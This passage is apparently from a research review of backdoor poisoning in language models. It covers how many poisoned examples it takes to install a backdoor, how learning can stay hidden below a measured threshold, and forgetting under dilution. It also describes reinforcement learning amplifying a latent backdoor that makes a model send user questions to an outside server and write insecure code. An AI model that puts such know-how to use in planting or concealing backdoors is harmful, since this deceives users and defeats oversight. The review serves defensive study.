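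Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, which combine stored patterns, or "memory vectors", into an output. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the model draws on these vectors. It falls during pretraining as the model comes to rely on a smaller set, so new facts have to overwrite vectors already in heavy use. Knowledge entropy and learning had a correlation of 0.94 across checkpoints, but this is weak evidence on its own because both change steadily over time. The researchers therefore also boosted the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. This improved its learning, though not to the level of a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy.

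The two OLMo experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured the gain just after each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues tested only at the end, after the model had had time to forget. Facts that the final checkpoint saw only once ended up slightly less probable than before the extra training. Late checkpoints may therefore learn new material about as well as early ones but lose it faster when a high learning rate keeps changing the weights. If backdoors behave the same way, the threshold for forming one would stay about the same late in training, but the threshold for making it last would rise.

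Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that later Pythia checkpoints memorised inserted text more readily than earlier ones, and *Position* (2026), a call for more research on training dynamics, cites a similar finding. But the first paper used checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and the earliest had barely learned English. Kim and colleagues found that OLMo reached a stable state only around step 118,000, and they place all of Pythia's training before the equivalent point. New facts may therefore become easier to learn at first and harder much later, in a period that the Pythia backdoor experiment does not cover.

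In more recent work, the decline comes very late. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages, one after another, at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. At intervals, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in its training data, and measured how fast it learned. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest models also slowed when the eight languages were mixed together from the start, as in ordinary pretraining.

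The slowdown was small and began later in larger models. The researchers' fitted curve predicts that it starts at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These predictions extrapolate a long way from 314 million parameters, but they roughly agree with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). That paper found that a 1-billion-parameter model became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while a 7-billion-parameter model showed no consistent sign of this by 2 trillion.

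At a fixed learning rate, there is little sign that a backdoor forms more or less easily at different points in the first 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Any later loss of learning ability would raise the threshold, probably by a modest amount, and in OLMo that loss nearly vanished at a low learning rate. Fine-tuning is a clearer exception, because the order of the data changed the outcome in the Llama runs with 20 poisoned examples even though the learning rate was constant. Later clean data also changed the outcome by eroding the effect of early poison. This erosion is the largest timing effect that remains at a constant learning rate, but it affects how long a backdoor lasts and hardly changes how many examples it takes to form one.

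## Does a model below the threshold learn nothing?

A model trained on too few poisoned examples has an ASR at or near zero. It may have learned nothing about the backdoor, or it may have partly learned the backdoor without its output changing yet.

### How gradual learning can look abrupt

Suppose a backdoor makes a model write a 20-token command, and an attack counts as successful only if all 20 tokens are correct. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.50, independently of the others, it writes the whole command with probability 0.50²⁰, or about one in a million. At 0.80 per token, it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 0.90 about 12%, and at 0.99 about 82%. The per-token probability could therefore rise from 0.50 to 0.80 while the measured ASR stayed near zero.

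Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. They assumed that a model's error per token falls smoothly as the model grows, and showed that scores on a test requiring *L* correct tokens still rise sharply, because the probability of getting all *L* tokens right is the probability of getting one right raised to the power *L*.

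They then tested the idea on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When the answers had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. By adding test questions, they also found that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the task, beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

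The same reasoning applies if the poison count replaces model size, but length has a weaker effect. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent. The tokens of a memorised command are probably strongly dependent, since a model that has begun the command will tend to finish it. In that case, the ASR depends mostly on the one token where the triggered answer first differs from the normal one. Length can't explain the threshold in Lelle's classifier, because its whole answer is a single word.

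Later work has disputed how far the argument goes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability of the correct answer across training checkpoints and found that it too began to improve only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where the jump still appears under a different measure. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below their cut-off, despite the rise from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly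 at the same time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

A steep ASR curve is therefore poor evidence that a model learns a backdoor suddenly. Showing that it learns the backdoor gradually would require separate measurements.

### One model, several thresholds

An invented example shows how much the test matters. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and its log-odds of giving the wrong label on triggered prompts start at −7 and rise by 0.35 with each poisoned example. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, so zero means an even chance.) This model doesn't change suddenly at any count. The table gives its ASR under three ways of testing.

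| Poison count | One random sample | Greedy decoding | Any success in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0% | 15% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% | 61% |
| 15 | 15% | 0% | 99% |
| 19 | 41% | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| 21 | 59% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 25 | 85% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

With greedy decoding, the backdoor's success rate jumps from 0 to 100% at 20 poisoned examples. Scoring 32 attempts together, as the agentic pretraining study did, lowers the point where the success rate reaches 50% to about 9 examples.

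Real curves under greedy decoding are less abrupt because prompts differ. At 15 poisoned examples, Lelle's trigger changed the label on 31% of prompts, presumably those where the model already gave the right label the lowest probability. If so, the trigger probably also made the wrong label more likely on many of the other 69%, but not enough to overtake the right one. Lelle's tests recorded only the label the model chose, so they can't confirm this.

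The gibberish experiments avoided the problem with greedy decoding by using random sampling, but they had a fixed cut-off. Souly and colleagues required perplexity to rise by 50. For a model whose normal perplexity is 20, this means the average surprise per token must increase by ln(70/20), or 1.25. A required rise of 200 would mean an increase of 2.40. If surprise grew steadily with each poisoned document, the stricter cut-off would almost double the threshold. The increase in surprise needed for a rise of 50 also depends on the model's normal perplexity. It is 1.79 if normal perplexity is 10, but only 0.69 if it is 50.

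### Looking inside the model

A model can hold information that almost never reaches its output. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the facts that language models state with the facts that a simple classifier can read from their internal activity. The classifier learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of questions, it scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The comparison gives the model slightly too much credit, because recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it. The experiment also tested factual knowledge and did not involve triggers.

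For backdoors, Lelle offers some evidence from the weights of models near the threshold. One statistic, how much the size of the LoRA weight changes varies across layers, separated all 30 adapters trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples from four clean ones. Some of the poisoned adapters had weak backdoors, so the poison had left a trace in the weights before the attack became reliable.

This does not yet show hidden learning below the threshold. None of the 30 adapters was trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, the counts at which the ASR was no higher than in a clean model. Four clean adapters are also a small sample, and the larger weight changes may have nothing to do with the trigger, since examples with contradictory labels are harder to fit. Lelle did include adapters with 3 and 5 poisoned examples for the 7-billion-parameter model, but there the statistic barely distinguished poisoned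 adapters from clean ones. A randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the seed affected the weights more than the poison did.

Lelle also tried 21 different prefixes on an adapter of the smaller model trained with 5 poisoned examples. The results were indistinguishable from a clean adapter's, and Lelle concludes that the poisoned adapter contains no functional backdoor. That is fair as a statement about behaviour, but the test again used greedy decoding, so the wrong label could have become ten times as probable without changing the results.

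### How reward brings out a rare behaviour

The most direct evidence of learning below a threshold comes from *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on data that included some poisoned examples, in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this on 0 to 0.2% of prompts. The researchers then trained them on tasks without poison using ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on those tasks, and to about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude on questions from other datasets.

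Use of the server rose because the server returned correct answers. The training method generates several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a hard question four times, and only the attempt that uses the server is right. That attempt earns a reward of 1, above the average of 0.25, so training makes the server call more likely. If no attempt uses the server and all four fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

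The process is therefore self-reinforcing, because the more often the model calls the server, the more chances training has to reward the call. When the model calls the server on 0.2% of attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of four contain a call that training could reward. At a rate of 2%, 8% of groups do, and at 20%, 59%. The rate should therefore stay low for a long time and then climb quickly. Qwen's rate followed this pattern, staying at the bottom of the chart for 144 steps and then rising to nearly 100% by step 300.

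The reward advantage of server calls appeared around step 80, well before the rate visibly rose, which supports this explanation. The model must therefore have made some calls before step 144, even though the paper reports a rate of exactly zero until then, because without any calls there would have been no rewards to compare. The Qwen runs generated 64 answers per step, so a rate of 0.1% would produce about one call every 16 steps, which is easy to miss on a chart.

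Those models had learned to call the server on any prompt, so the headline figures don't involve a trigger, and the versions with a trigger are more relevant here. The researchers gave Qwen 30 poisoned examples, and they report that the triggered behaviour appears sharply at 40 to 45, apparently measured before reinforcement learning. Qwen was therefore below its threshold, and it showed the behaviour on about 1% of test prompts with the trigger. Reinforcement learning raised that to about 30%, while the rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude, with only 9 poisoned examples, went from near its baseline to about 73% with the trigger and about 7% without it.

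In a side experiment, Qwen never called the server without poisoned examples, which suggests that reinforcement learning could not have discovered the server by itself. The server's replies in this experiment also contained insecure code, which the model gradually learned to write even when it didn't contact the server. Its rate of insecure code stayed at 2% without poisoned examples, but reached 26%, 52% and 72% with 80, 100 and 300 of them.

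The conditions favoured the attack. The server had the correct answer to every training question, and the researchers expect no amplification of a behaviour that doesn't affect reward. A backdoor that produces gibberish would lower reward and should fade. One Qwen model trained with less poison also showed no amplification over the same 600 steps, so the attack still needed some minimum amount of poison. That model may have learned nothing, or it may have been so unlikely to call the server that it never did so during those steps and was never rewarded for it. The experiments show latent learning at a few poison counts, in models where the behaviour was very rare but probably not absent. These results can't be extended to every count below every threshold.

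### The case for two distinct outcomes

In some results, backdoor learning looks closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. In the agent experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, four runs with nearly identical training losses ended with very different ASRs. One reading is that training can end either with the backdoor or without it, depending on the seed.

The similar losses are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The loss is an average over all the tokens the model learns to write, and the decision to add the hidden command may depend on just one of them. Suppose that each conversation has 500 such tokens, that 46% of conversations are poisoned, as in those runs, and that a failed model gives the deciding token a probability of 0.37, while a successful one gives it a probability near 1. The losses would then differ by about 0.001, much less than the 0.007 spread across the four runs. Greedy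 decoding always picks the most likely token, so two very similar models could also differ in whether they add the command.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide much better support in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, because they trained models with enough random seeds to see the whole distribution of outcomes. In one experiment, they reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model and trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

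The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the correct answers, and a statistical test for two peaks gave *p* < 0.001. So at least some sudden changes are not caused by scoring answers as right or wrong. Log-probability also showed separate groups of runs at 5%, where accuracy had been similarly low in nearly every run.

A second experiment, on adding long numbers, used 200 training seeds at each model size. The most common score jumped at one size, but the fraction of runs that succeeded rose gradually. Individual runs can therefore switch abruptly while the chance of success changes smoothly. If backdoors behave like this, a threshold is the poison count at which about half of runs succeed. However, none of these tasks involved a trigger, and changing the training mixture altered both the number and the share of relevant examples.

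The evidence from actual backdoors is mixed. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a study of systems that interpret speech, repeated an attack that had reached an ASR of 99.3% with 1.5% poison. Over ten seeds, the ASR averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points. At 10% poison, the average was 93.5% and the standard deviation 4.4 points. Outcomes vary most near the threshold, but a mean and a standard deviation can't show whether they form two clusters or one broad spread. Lelle's three runs at 19 examples are evidence against two clusters, since all of them ended near the middle of the range.

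Finding two clusters also wouldn't show whether the failed runs had learned anything, because the lower cluster could match clean models exactly or sit slightly above them.

### A measurement that could decide

A better experiment would calculate the probability of the target behaviour directly instead of waiting for the model to produce it. A researcher can feed the model a triggered prompt followed by the attacker's answer and read off the probability of each token. This gives an exact value even for an answer that appears once in a million samples. The researcher should separately report the probability of the first token that differs from the normal answer, because the tokens after it may be easy to predict.

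The probability could rise for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so the useful quantity is a difference. For each run, one would take the log-probability of the target answer with the trigger, subtract the log-probability without it, and compare the result with the same difference in models trained on clean data only. Inputs that resemble the trigger would show whether the model had learned that trigger or was reacting to anything unusual. With several dozen seeds at each count, from zero to well above the threshold, the competing accounts predict different results:

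| Account | Average difference below the threshold | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning | Above clean models, and growing with the count | One cluster that moves steadily |
| Hard minimum | Same as clean models | One cluster that moves abruptly at the minimum |
| Two outcomes | Depends on how many runs succeed | Two clusters, with more runs in the upper one as the count rises |

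A more telling internal test is whether the activity that represents the trigger also pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. Detecting the trigger in that activity would prove little, since a clean model also has to represent the words in its prompt. Lelle took an adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples and replaced the output of one component in four neighbouring layers with a clean adapter's output, which cut the ASR from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to adapters trained with 5 or 10 poisoned examples, and recording the probability of the wrong label instead of the final choice, would show whether they already contain a weaker version of the same mechanism. Each adapter takes only 200 training steps, so running the many seeds this comparison needs would be practical.

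## How could training dynamics produce a fixed exposure requirement?

In most experiments so far, the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs changes little as the clean data grows. Two simple models of training show how this could happen. In the accumulation model, each exposure to a poisoned example slightly strengthens a stored association, and clean training weakens it. In the two-part model, the backdoor consists of a trigger detector and a link to the output, and neither can grow much without the other. Both models use illustrative numbers that don't describe any real network.

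### Accumulation with forgetting

Suppose each exposure adds an amount *g* to the strength of the association, a fraction *r* of the strength survives until the next exposure, and the behaviour appears at strength *m*. After *k* exposures, the strength is

*g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*k*−1)) = *g*(1 − *r*^*k*)/(1 − *r*).

Suppose each exposure adds *g* = 0.1 to the behaviour's strength, and the behaviour appears when its strength reaches *m* = 10. With no forgetting, this takes 100 exposures. If a fraction *r* of the strength survives each gap between exposures, the strength climbs towards a limit of *g*/(1 − *r*). When 99.5% survives, the limit is 20, and the strength passes 10 after about 138 exposures. When only 95% survives, the limit is 2, so the behaviour never appears. More than 99% must survive for the behaviour to appear, because at 99% the limit is exactly 10.

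More clean data means longer gaps between exposures and therefore a lower *r*. Suppose that clean training shrinks the strength exponentially, leaving 37% after a "forgetting time" of *T* steps. If the exposures are spread evenly over a run of *D* steps, the number needed is approximately

(*m*/*g*) · *x*/(1 − e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *D*/*T*.

| Length of run, in forgetting times | Exposures needed | Exposures needed per forgetting time |
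|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 1,051 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 254 |
| 1 | 158 | 158 |
| 2 | 231 | 116 |
| 5 | 503 | 101 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the short runs, making training five times as long raises the requirement by only a fifth, so the threshold is close to a fixed count. It becomes a fixed share of training in the long runs, where doubling the length doubles the requirement.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar process, in which a developer hands out training steps to outside trainers, some of them malicious. Suppose a backdoor needs five poisoned steps and each step has a one in ten chance of being poisoned. If clean steps don't undo the attacker's progress, the backdoor takes 50 steps on average. If a single clean step undoes all of it, the five poisoned steps must come in a row, which takes 111,110 steps on average.

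They also trained an image classifier. By their calibration, two poisoned steps installed a backdoor that lasted through 27 clean steps. ASR fell between the no-forgetting and full-reset extremes. It was close to the no-forgetting case when half the trainers were malicious, and it moved towards the full-reset case as the honest share grew. This is a fairly weak test because the two extremes are so far apart, but it shows that forgetting can be fast enough for the poison share to matter.

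### Measured gains and forgetting

Chang and colleagues made the closest measurements for language models by inserting invented facts into OLMo's pretraining data. The log-probability of a fact rose most at the first exposure. Each later exposure, up to the tenth, added a roughly constant amount, as the accumulation model assumes. This analysis excluded cases in which an exposure failed to raise the probability above its level before the model had seen the fact.

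Forgetting was faster with smaller batches. With OLMo's normal batches of 2,048 sequences, the researchers extrapolated that the gain would disappear completely after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the type of test. With batches of 128, the range was about 2 to 9 billion tokens, although each exposure produced a larger gain. An exposure count measured with one batch size may therefore not apply to another, even with the same data.

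Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures beyond which a model cannot learn a fact, however long it trains. The accumulation model produces this kind of share threshold when forgetting is fast. In that model, though, an interval slightly shorter than the maximum may still be too long, because the strength can level off below *m*.

We can combine these measurements with the accumulation model to predict how the number of documents needed for the gibberish backdoor changes with training length. Suppose a poisoned document's effect fades along the logarithmic curve described earlier for the invented facts and disappears after 100 billion tokens. In the pretraining experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model's shortest run was 20 billion tokens and its longest was 80 billion. The average poisoned document would retain about 28% of its effect at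 the end of the shortest run and 13% at the end of the longest, so the longest should have needed about twice as many documents. For the 600-million-parameter model, the predicted increase is about 1.6-fold.

Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor began to appear at about the same number of documents in all of these runs. A 1.6-fold difference might not be visible in their noisy curves, but a doubling should have been. Perhaps training on clean text weakens a backdoor more slowly than it weakens an invented fact, because clean text almost never contains the trigger but often contains words that compete with the fact.

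### Two parts that grow together

A backdoor needs a detector that recognises the trigger and a link that turns the detection into the behaviour. If their strengths are *a* and *b*, we can model the strength of the whole backdoor as the product *ab*. Training strengthens a part to the extent that doing so reduces the error. Because the detector's signal affects the behaviour only through the link, improving either part reduces the error only if the other already works to some degree. Each exposure therefore strengthens each part in proportion to the other's strength.

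If the two parts start out equal, their product grows exponentially. Starting at strength *e* and growing at rate *c* per exposure, it reaches full strength (1) after about ln(1/*e*)/*c* exposures. With *e* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.05, that is 6.9/0.05, or about 138 exposures.

After half of the 138 required exposures, the backdoor has only about 3% of the required strength. A model trained this far would probably look clean in an ordinary test, even though its backdoor is about 30 times as strong as at the start. In the accumulation model that also needs 138 exposures, the backdoor has 58% of the required strength at the halfway point.

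The mathematics comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a study of deep linear networks. Each layer in these networks only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two such layers can compute only what a single layer can, but they learn differently because the error depends on a product of weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which builds on this theory, also stresses that adding a hidden layer dramatically changes the learning dynamics.

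For a single association between an input pattern and an output pattern, Saxe and colleagues derive the equations

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and *τ* d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*).

Here *s* is the strength of the association in the data, and *τ* is one divided by the learning rate. If *a* and *b* are equal, their product *u* follows

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

While *u* is small, the bracketed term is almost equal to *s* and *u* grows exponentially. As *u* approaches *s*, the remaining error shrinks and learning stops. The resulting S-shaped curve reaches half its final height after time (*τ*/2*s*) · ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀), where *u*₀ is the starting value.

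With this levelling-off and the illustrative numbers, the backdoor reaches 10% of its full strength at about 94 exposures, 50% at 138, and 90% at about 182. There is no hard minimum number of exposures, but most of the visible change happens in the second half.

The equations also explain why the requirement is a number of exposures. Their unit of time is one pass through the data, and *s* is a sum over all the training examples, to which clean examples without the trigger add nothing. Ten times as many poisoned examples make *s* ten times as large, so the model needs about a tenth as many passes. The number of exposures (poisoned examples multiplied by passes) stays almost the same.

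That last step assumes that different input patterns don't overlap, as Saxe and colleagues do to solve the equations. Input patterns do overlap in a language model, so clean training can weaken the backdoor. Saxe and colleagues found that their curves approximated a small nonlinear network's learning well, but they warn that this probably depends on the task.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes the same levelling-off in training shared among many participants. In its account, the updates that build the backdoor grow, peak, and then shrink towards zero once the model has learned the association. This decline may be why 500 poisoned documents produced no stronger gibberish than 250. The paper attributes the initial growth to the large error at the start of training. In the two-part model, however, a large error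 isn't enough for fast learning, because each part's update is also multiplied by the strength of the other part, which is tiny at first.

### What the parts look like in a language model

Gaperon, a family of language models, provides some evidence about the parts of a real backdoor. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another trigger makes them switch to German.

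Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to locate the relevant components. They ran a model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. The model combined information about the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of its depth.

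The ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for the trigger overlapped with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would give almost no overlap. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse much of the model's existing mechanism for choosing a language.

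*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. Many attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the text, and none of these heads is responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that classifiers trained to recognise French mostly miss. A component in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words, and restoring that component's output alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

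Corrupting the signal at the last position in any layer disables the backdoor. The backdoor therefore depends on every stage, and one weak stage limits its overall strength, much as a small factor limits a product. But both studies examined finished models, so they can't show whether the stages developed together. Lasnier and colleagues also do not establish whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

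In the two-part model, a backdoor forms much faster if one part already exists. If the link to the output starts at full strength and only the detector has to grow from zero, the backdoor reaches half strength after about 24 exposures instead of 138. Learning also starts without a long plateau, so it looks more like accumulation. This might explain why the first exposure to an invented fact had such a large effect, since a pretrained model already has mechanisms for recalling facts.

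Whether a model can already produce the target behavior might also help explain the different thresholds in fine-tuning. Models that had already learned German or could already answer harmful requests needed tens of poisoned examples to switch to German or comply after a trigger, while the agent needed at least 750 to issue a hidden command. But those experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a suggestion. A cleaner test would plant the same language-switching backdoor in a model that knows the target language and one that has never seen it, although the latter would also have to learn the language.

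Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse the growth of a detector differently, using a single artificial neuron that can learn to respond to the square of a feature. If the feature can't adapt to the data, the trigger must be ten times as strong to make up for a hundredfold cut in the poison share. If it can adapt, poison turns it into a trigger detector, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on image data, networks that learned their features also needed weaker triggers than networks with fixed features at every poison share tested.

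Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with near-constant poison counts. Their equations offer only limited support, because they describe the end of training with unlimited data and include the poison share rather than the number of exposures. In their model, a smaller share still makes the attack harder, but much less so when the network can learn a detector.

### Testing the models against dilution

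The Llama fine-tuning runs are hard to reconcile with the accumulation model. With evenly spread poison, the fitted requirement rose only from about 17 to 20 poisoned examples as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The accumulation model produces an increase that small if the forgetting time is about 260,000 examples, which means a backdoor would keep nearly 70% of its strength through 100,000 clean examples. But when Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start and followed it with that much clean data, ASR ended near zero for every poison count they tried.

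The two-part model handles this better, because growth is multiplicative and relatively few exposures can make up a large loss of strength. With *e* = 0.001, losing 75% of the strength to forgetting over the whole run raises the requirement by only 20%, which matches the fitted increase. The same loss would leave an early backdoor at 25% of full strength at most, which could well be too weak to change the output. More poison at the start wouldn't help, because the strength levels off at 1. The accumulation model has no ceiling, so a backdoor from a large enough early block of poison would survive.

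Forgetting can still turn the two-part threshold into a share threshold. With *c* = 0.05, if the backdoor keeps 99.5% of its strength between exposures, the number of exposures needed rises from 138 to about 154. If it keeps only 95%, each exposure adds slightly less strength than is lost between exposures, so the backdoor never grows. The experiments in which dilution weakened a backdoor near its threshold fit either model.

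Retraining a model that has lost its backdoor would help tell these accounts apart. In the two-part model, a backdoor that has faded to 25% needs only about 28 more exposures to recover, compared with 138 to form initially. The analysis by Seddik and colleagues assumes an even faster recovery, in which one poisoned step restores a backdoor that has just faded below the success threshold. A researcher could measure the recovery speed by fine-tuning on clean data until ASR reaches zero, then counting the poisoned examples needed to restore the backdoor.

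### Learning rate

Under both models, halving the learning rate should double the requirement if nothing else changes, because each exposure moves the weights half as far. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate 16-fold raised the requirement only from 20 to 90 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues tested counts in steps of ten, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 4-fold to 9-fold, well below the predicted 16-fold.

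A lower learning rate should also slow forgetting, because clean steps move the weights less. The requirement would then rise less than 16-fold. The accumulation model can reproduce the observed 4.5-fold rise if the run at the highest learning rate lasts about four forgetting times.

But that explanation conflicts with the dilution results for the same model and behaviour. With so much forgetting, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples at the learning rate used in those runs should have raised the requirement nearly 40-fold, but it less than doubled. The two-part model, fitted to the same learning-rate results, also conflicts with them. It predicts a requirement of more than 1,500 poisoned examples in the larger dataset, compared with the 50 to 90 observed.

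The more likely explanation is that large steps are less efficient. An update follows the direction that reduces the error at the current weights, and a long step may go too far in that direction or disturb other weights that the backdoor depends on. Neither model includes this effect, and it is hard to check because OpenAI has not disclosed its training settings. Repeating the sweep on an open model, with a known optimiser and smaller increments in the poison count, would show whether the requirement follows a square root or levels off at high learning rates.

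### Packed batches and unlucky seeds

In the accumulation model, 500 poisoned examples have the same effect in one batch as in separate batches, apart from the forgetting in between. The grouping itself matters in the two-part model. All the examples in a batch act on the detector and link as they were before the step, so they can't build on one another's progress. The table shows how many poisoned examples it takes to reach full strength when every batch contains poison, using the same illustrative numbers.

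| Poisoned examples per batch | Steps needed | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 500 poisoned examples per batch slightly reduces the number of steps needed but more than triples the total number of poisoned examples. This resembles the Pythia result, in which denser batches needed more poisoned examples and slightly fewer steps. A threshold can therefore look like a fixed number of examples when poison is sparse and more like a fixed number of steps when it is dense.

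The match isn't strong evidence for two parts, because an ordinary feature of training could produce the same pattern. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a batch with five times as much poison doesn't move the weights five times as far. The accumulation model would also show diminishing returns if it included this scaling.

The two models also differ in how much they predict the threshold will vary across seeds. If the gain from each exposure varied at random by 50%, the total after 100 exposures would vary by only about 5%, because most of the variation would average out. The accumulation model therefore predicts similar thresholds across seeds, unless forgetting is so strong that the backdoor barely reaches the required strength.

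In the two-part model, chance differences in starting strength can grow large during training. Every tenfold reduction in starting strength adds about 46 exposures to the requirement. After 138 exposures, a run that started at 0.01 would be at about 91% of full strength, one that started at 0.001 at 50%, and one that started at 0.0001 at 9%.

The agent runs fit this prediction, since four seeds with the same 2,000 poisoned examples produced ASRs from 23% to nearly 100%. Lelle's three runs at 19 poisoned examples fit the accumulation model better, because their ASRs were close together in the middle of the range. Neither experiment varied the starting weights alone, so neither shows how much those weights matter. Training many adapters that differ only in their starting weights, on the same data in the same order, would test that directly.

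## What do studies of memorisation predict?

The accumulation and two-part models describe associations in general, so they should apply to memorised sentences and facts too. Researchers have measured the number of repetitions a language model needs to memorise a text or fact, and in much more detail than anyone has measured backdoors. Their results and explanations suggest whether a backdoor should need a minimum amount of poison, whether that minimum is a number of examples or a share of the training data, and how abruptly the backdoor should appear as poison is added.

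### Repeated text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo models on their own training data, the 825-gigabyte Pile. They picked sequences that occur between 2 and about 900 times, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens, and counted a sequence as memorised if greedy decoding reproduced all 50. The memorised fraction rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models rarely reproduced text with only a few copies, but there was no cut-off below which memorisation stopped. With 100 copies and 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model had memorised 53.6% of sequences.

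This gradual curve is an average over many texts, and each text could still have a sharp threshold. Some texts are easier to memorise than others. T5, a model family trained to fill in gaps, was more likely to memorise sequences with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196, apparently because the first group was mostly blank space.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text freely from language models and counted how often it reproduced training text. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. The rate rose smoothly, roughly as the cube of the number of copies.

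In the same study, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate for a 117-million-parameter model, whereas the cubic relation implies that doubling the copies would raise it eightfold. Both changes double the exposures, but only extra copies raise the text's share of the data. The share may therefore matter as well as the count, though the comparison is loose because often-copied texts differ from rare ones in other ways.

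*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports the result closest to a threshold, in attempts to extract real email addresses from models trained on the Pile. The attacks recovered 3 of 1,806 addresses that occurred once (about 1 in 600) and 1,191 of 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (about 1 in 4). The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply.

The threshold depends on the criterion here too. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) puts the threshold for Lag-Llama, a forecasting model, at 80 exposures, where the average improvement became statistically detectable. It took 320 exposures for half of the planted data to stand out individually.

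### Can one copy be enough?

Models sometimes reproduce text that seems to occur only once. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a model called Comma wrote freely, and some of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. In 18% of those outputs, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied passage occurred once in the training data. This doesn't mean that a single copy is easy to memorise, because a dataset presumably contains far more unrepeated passages than repeated ones.

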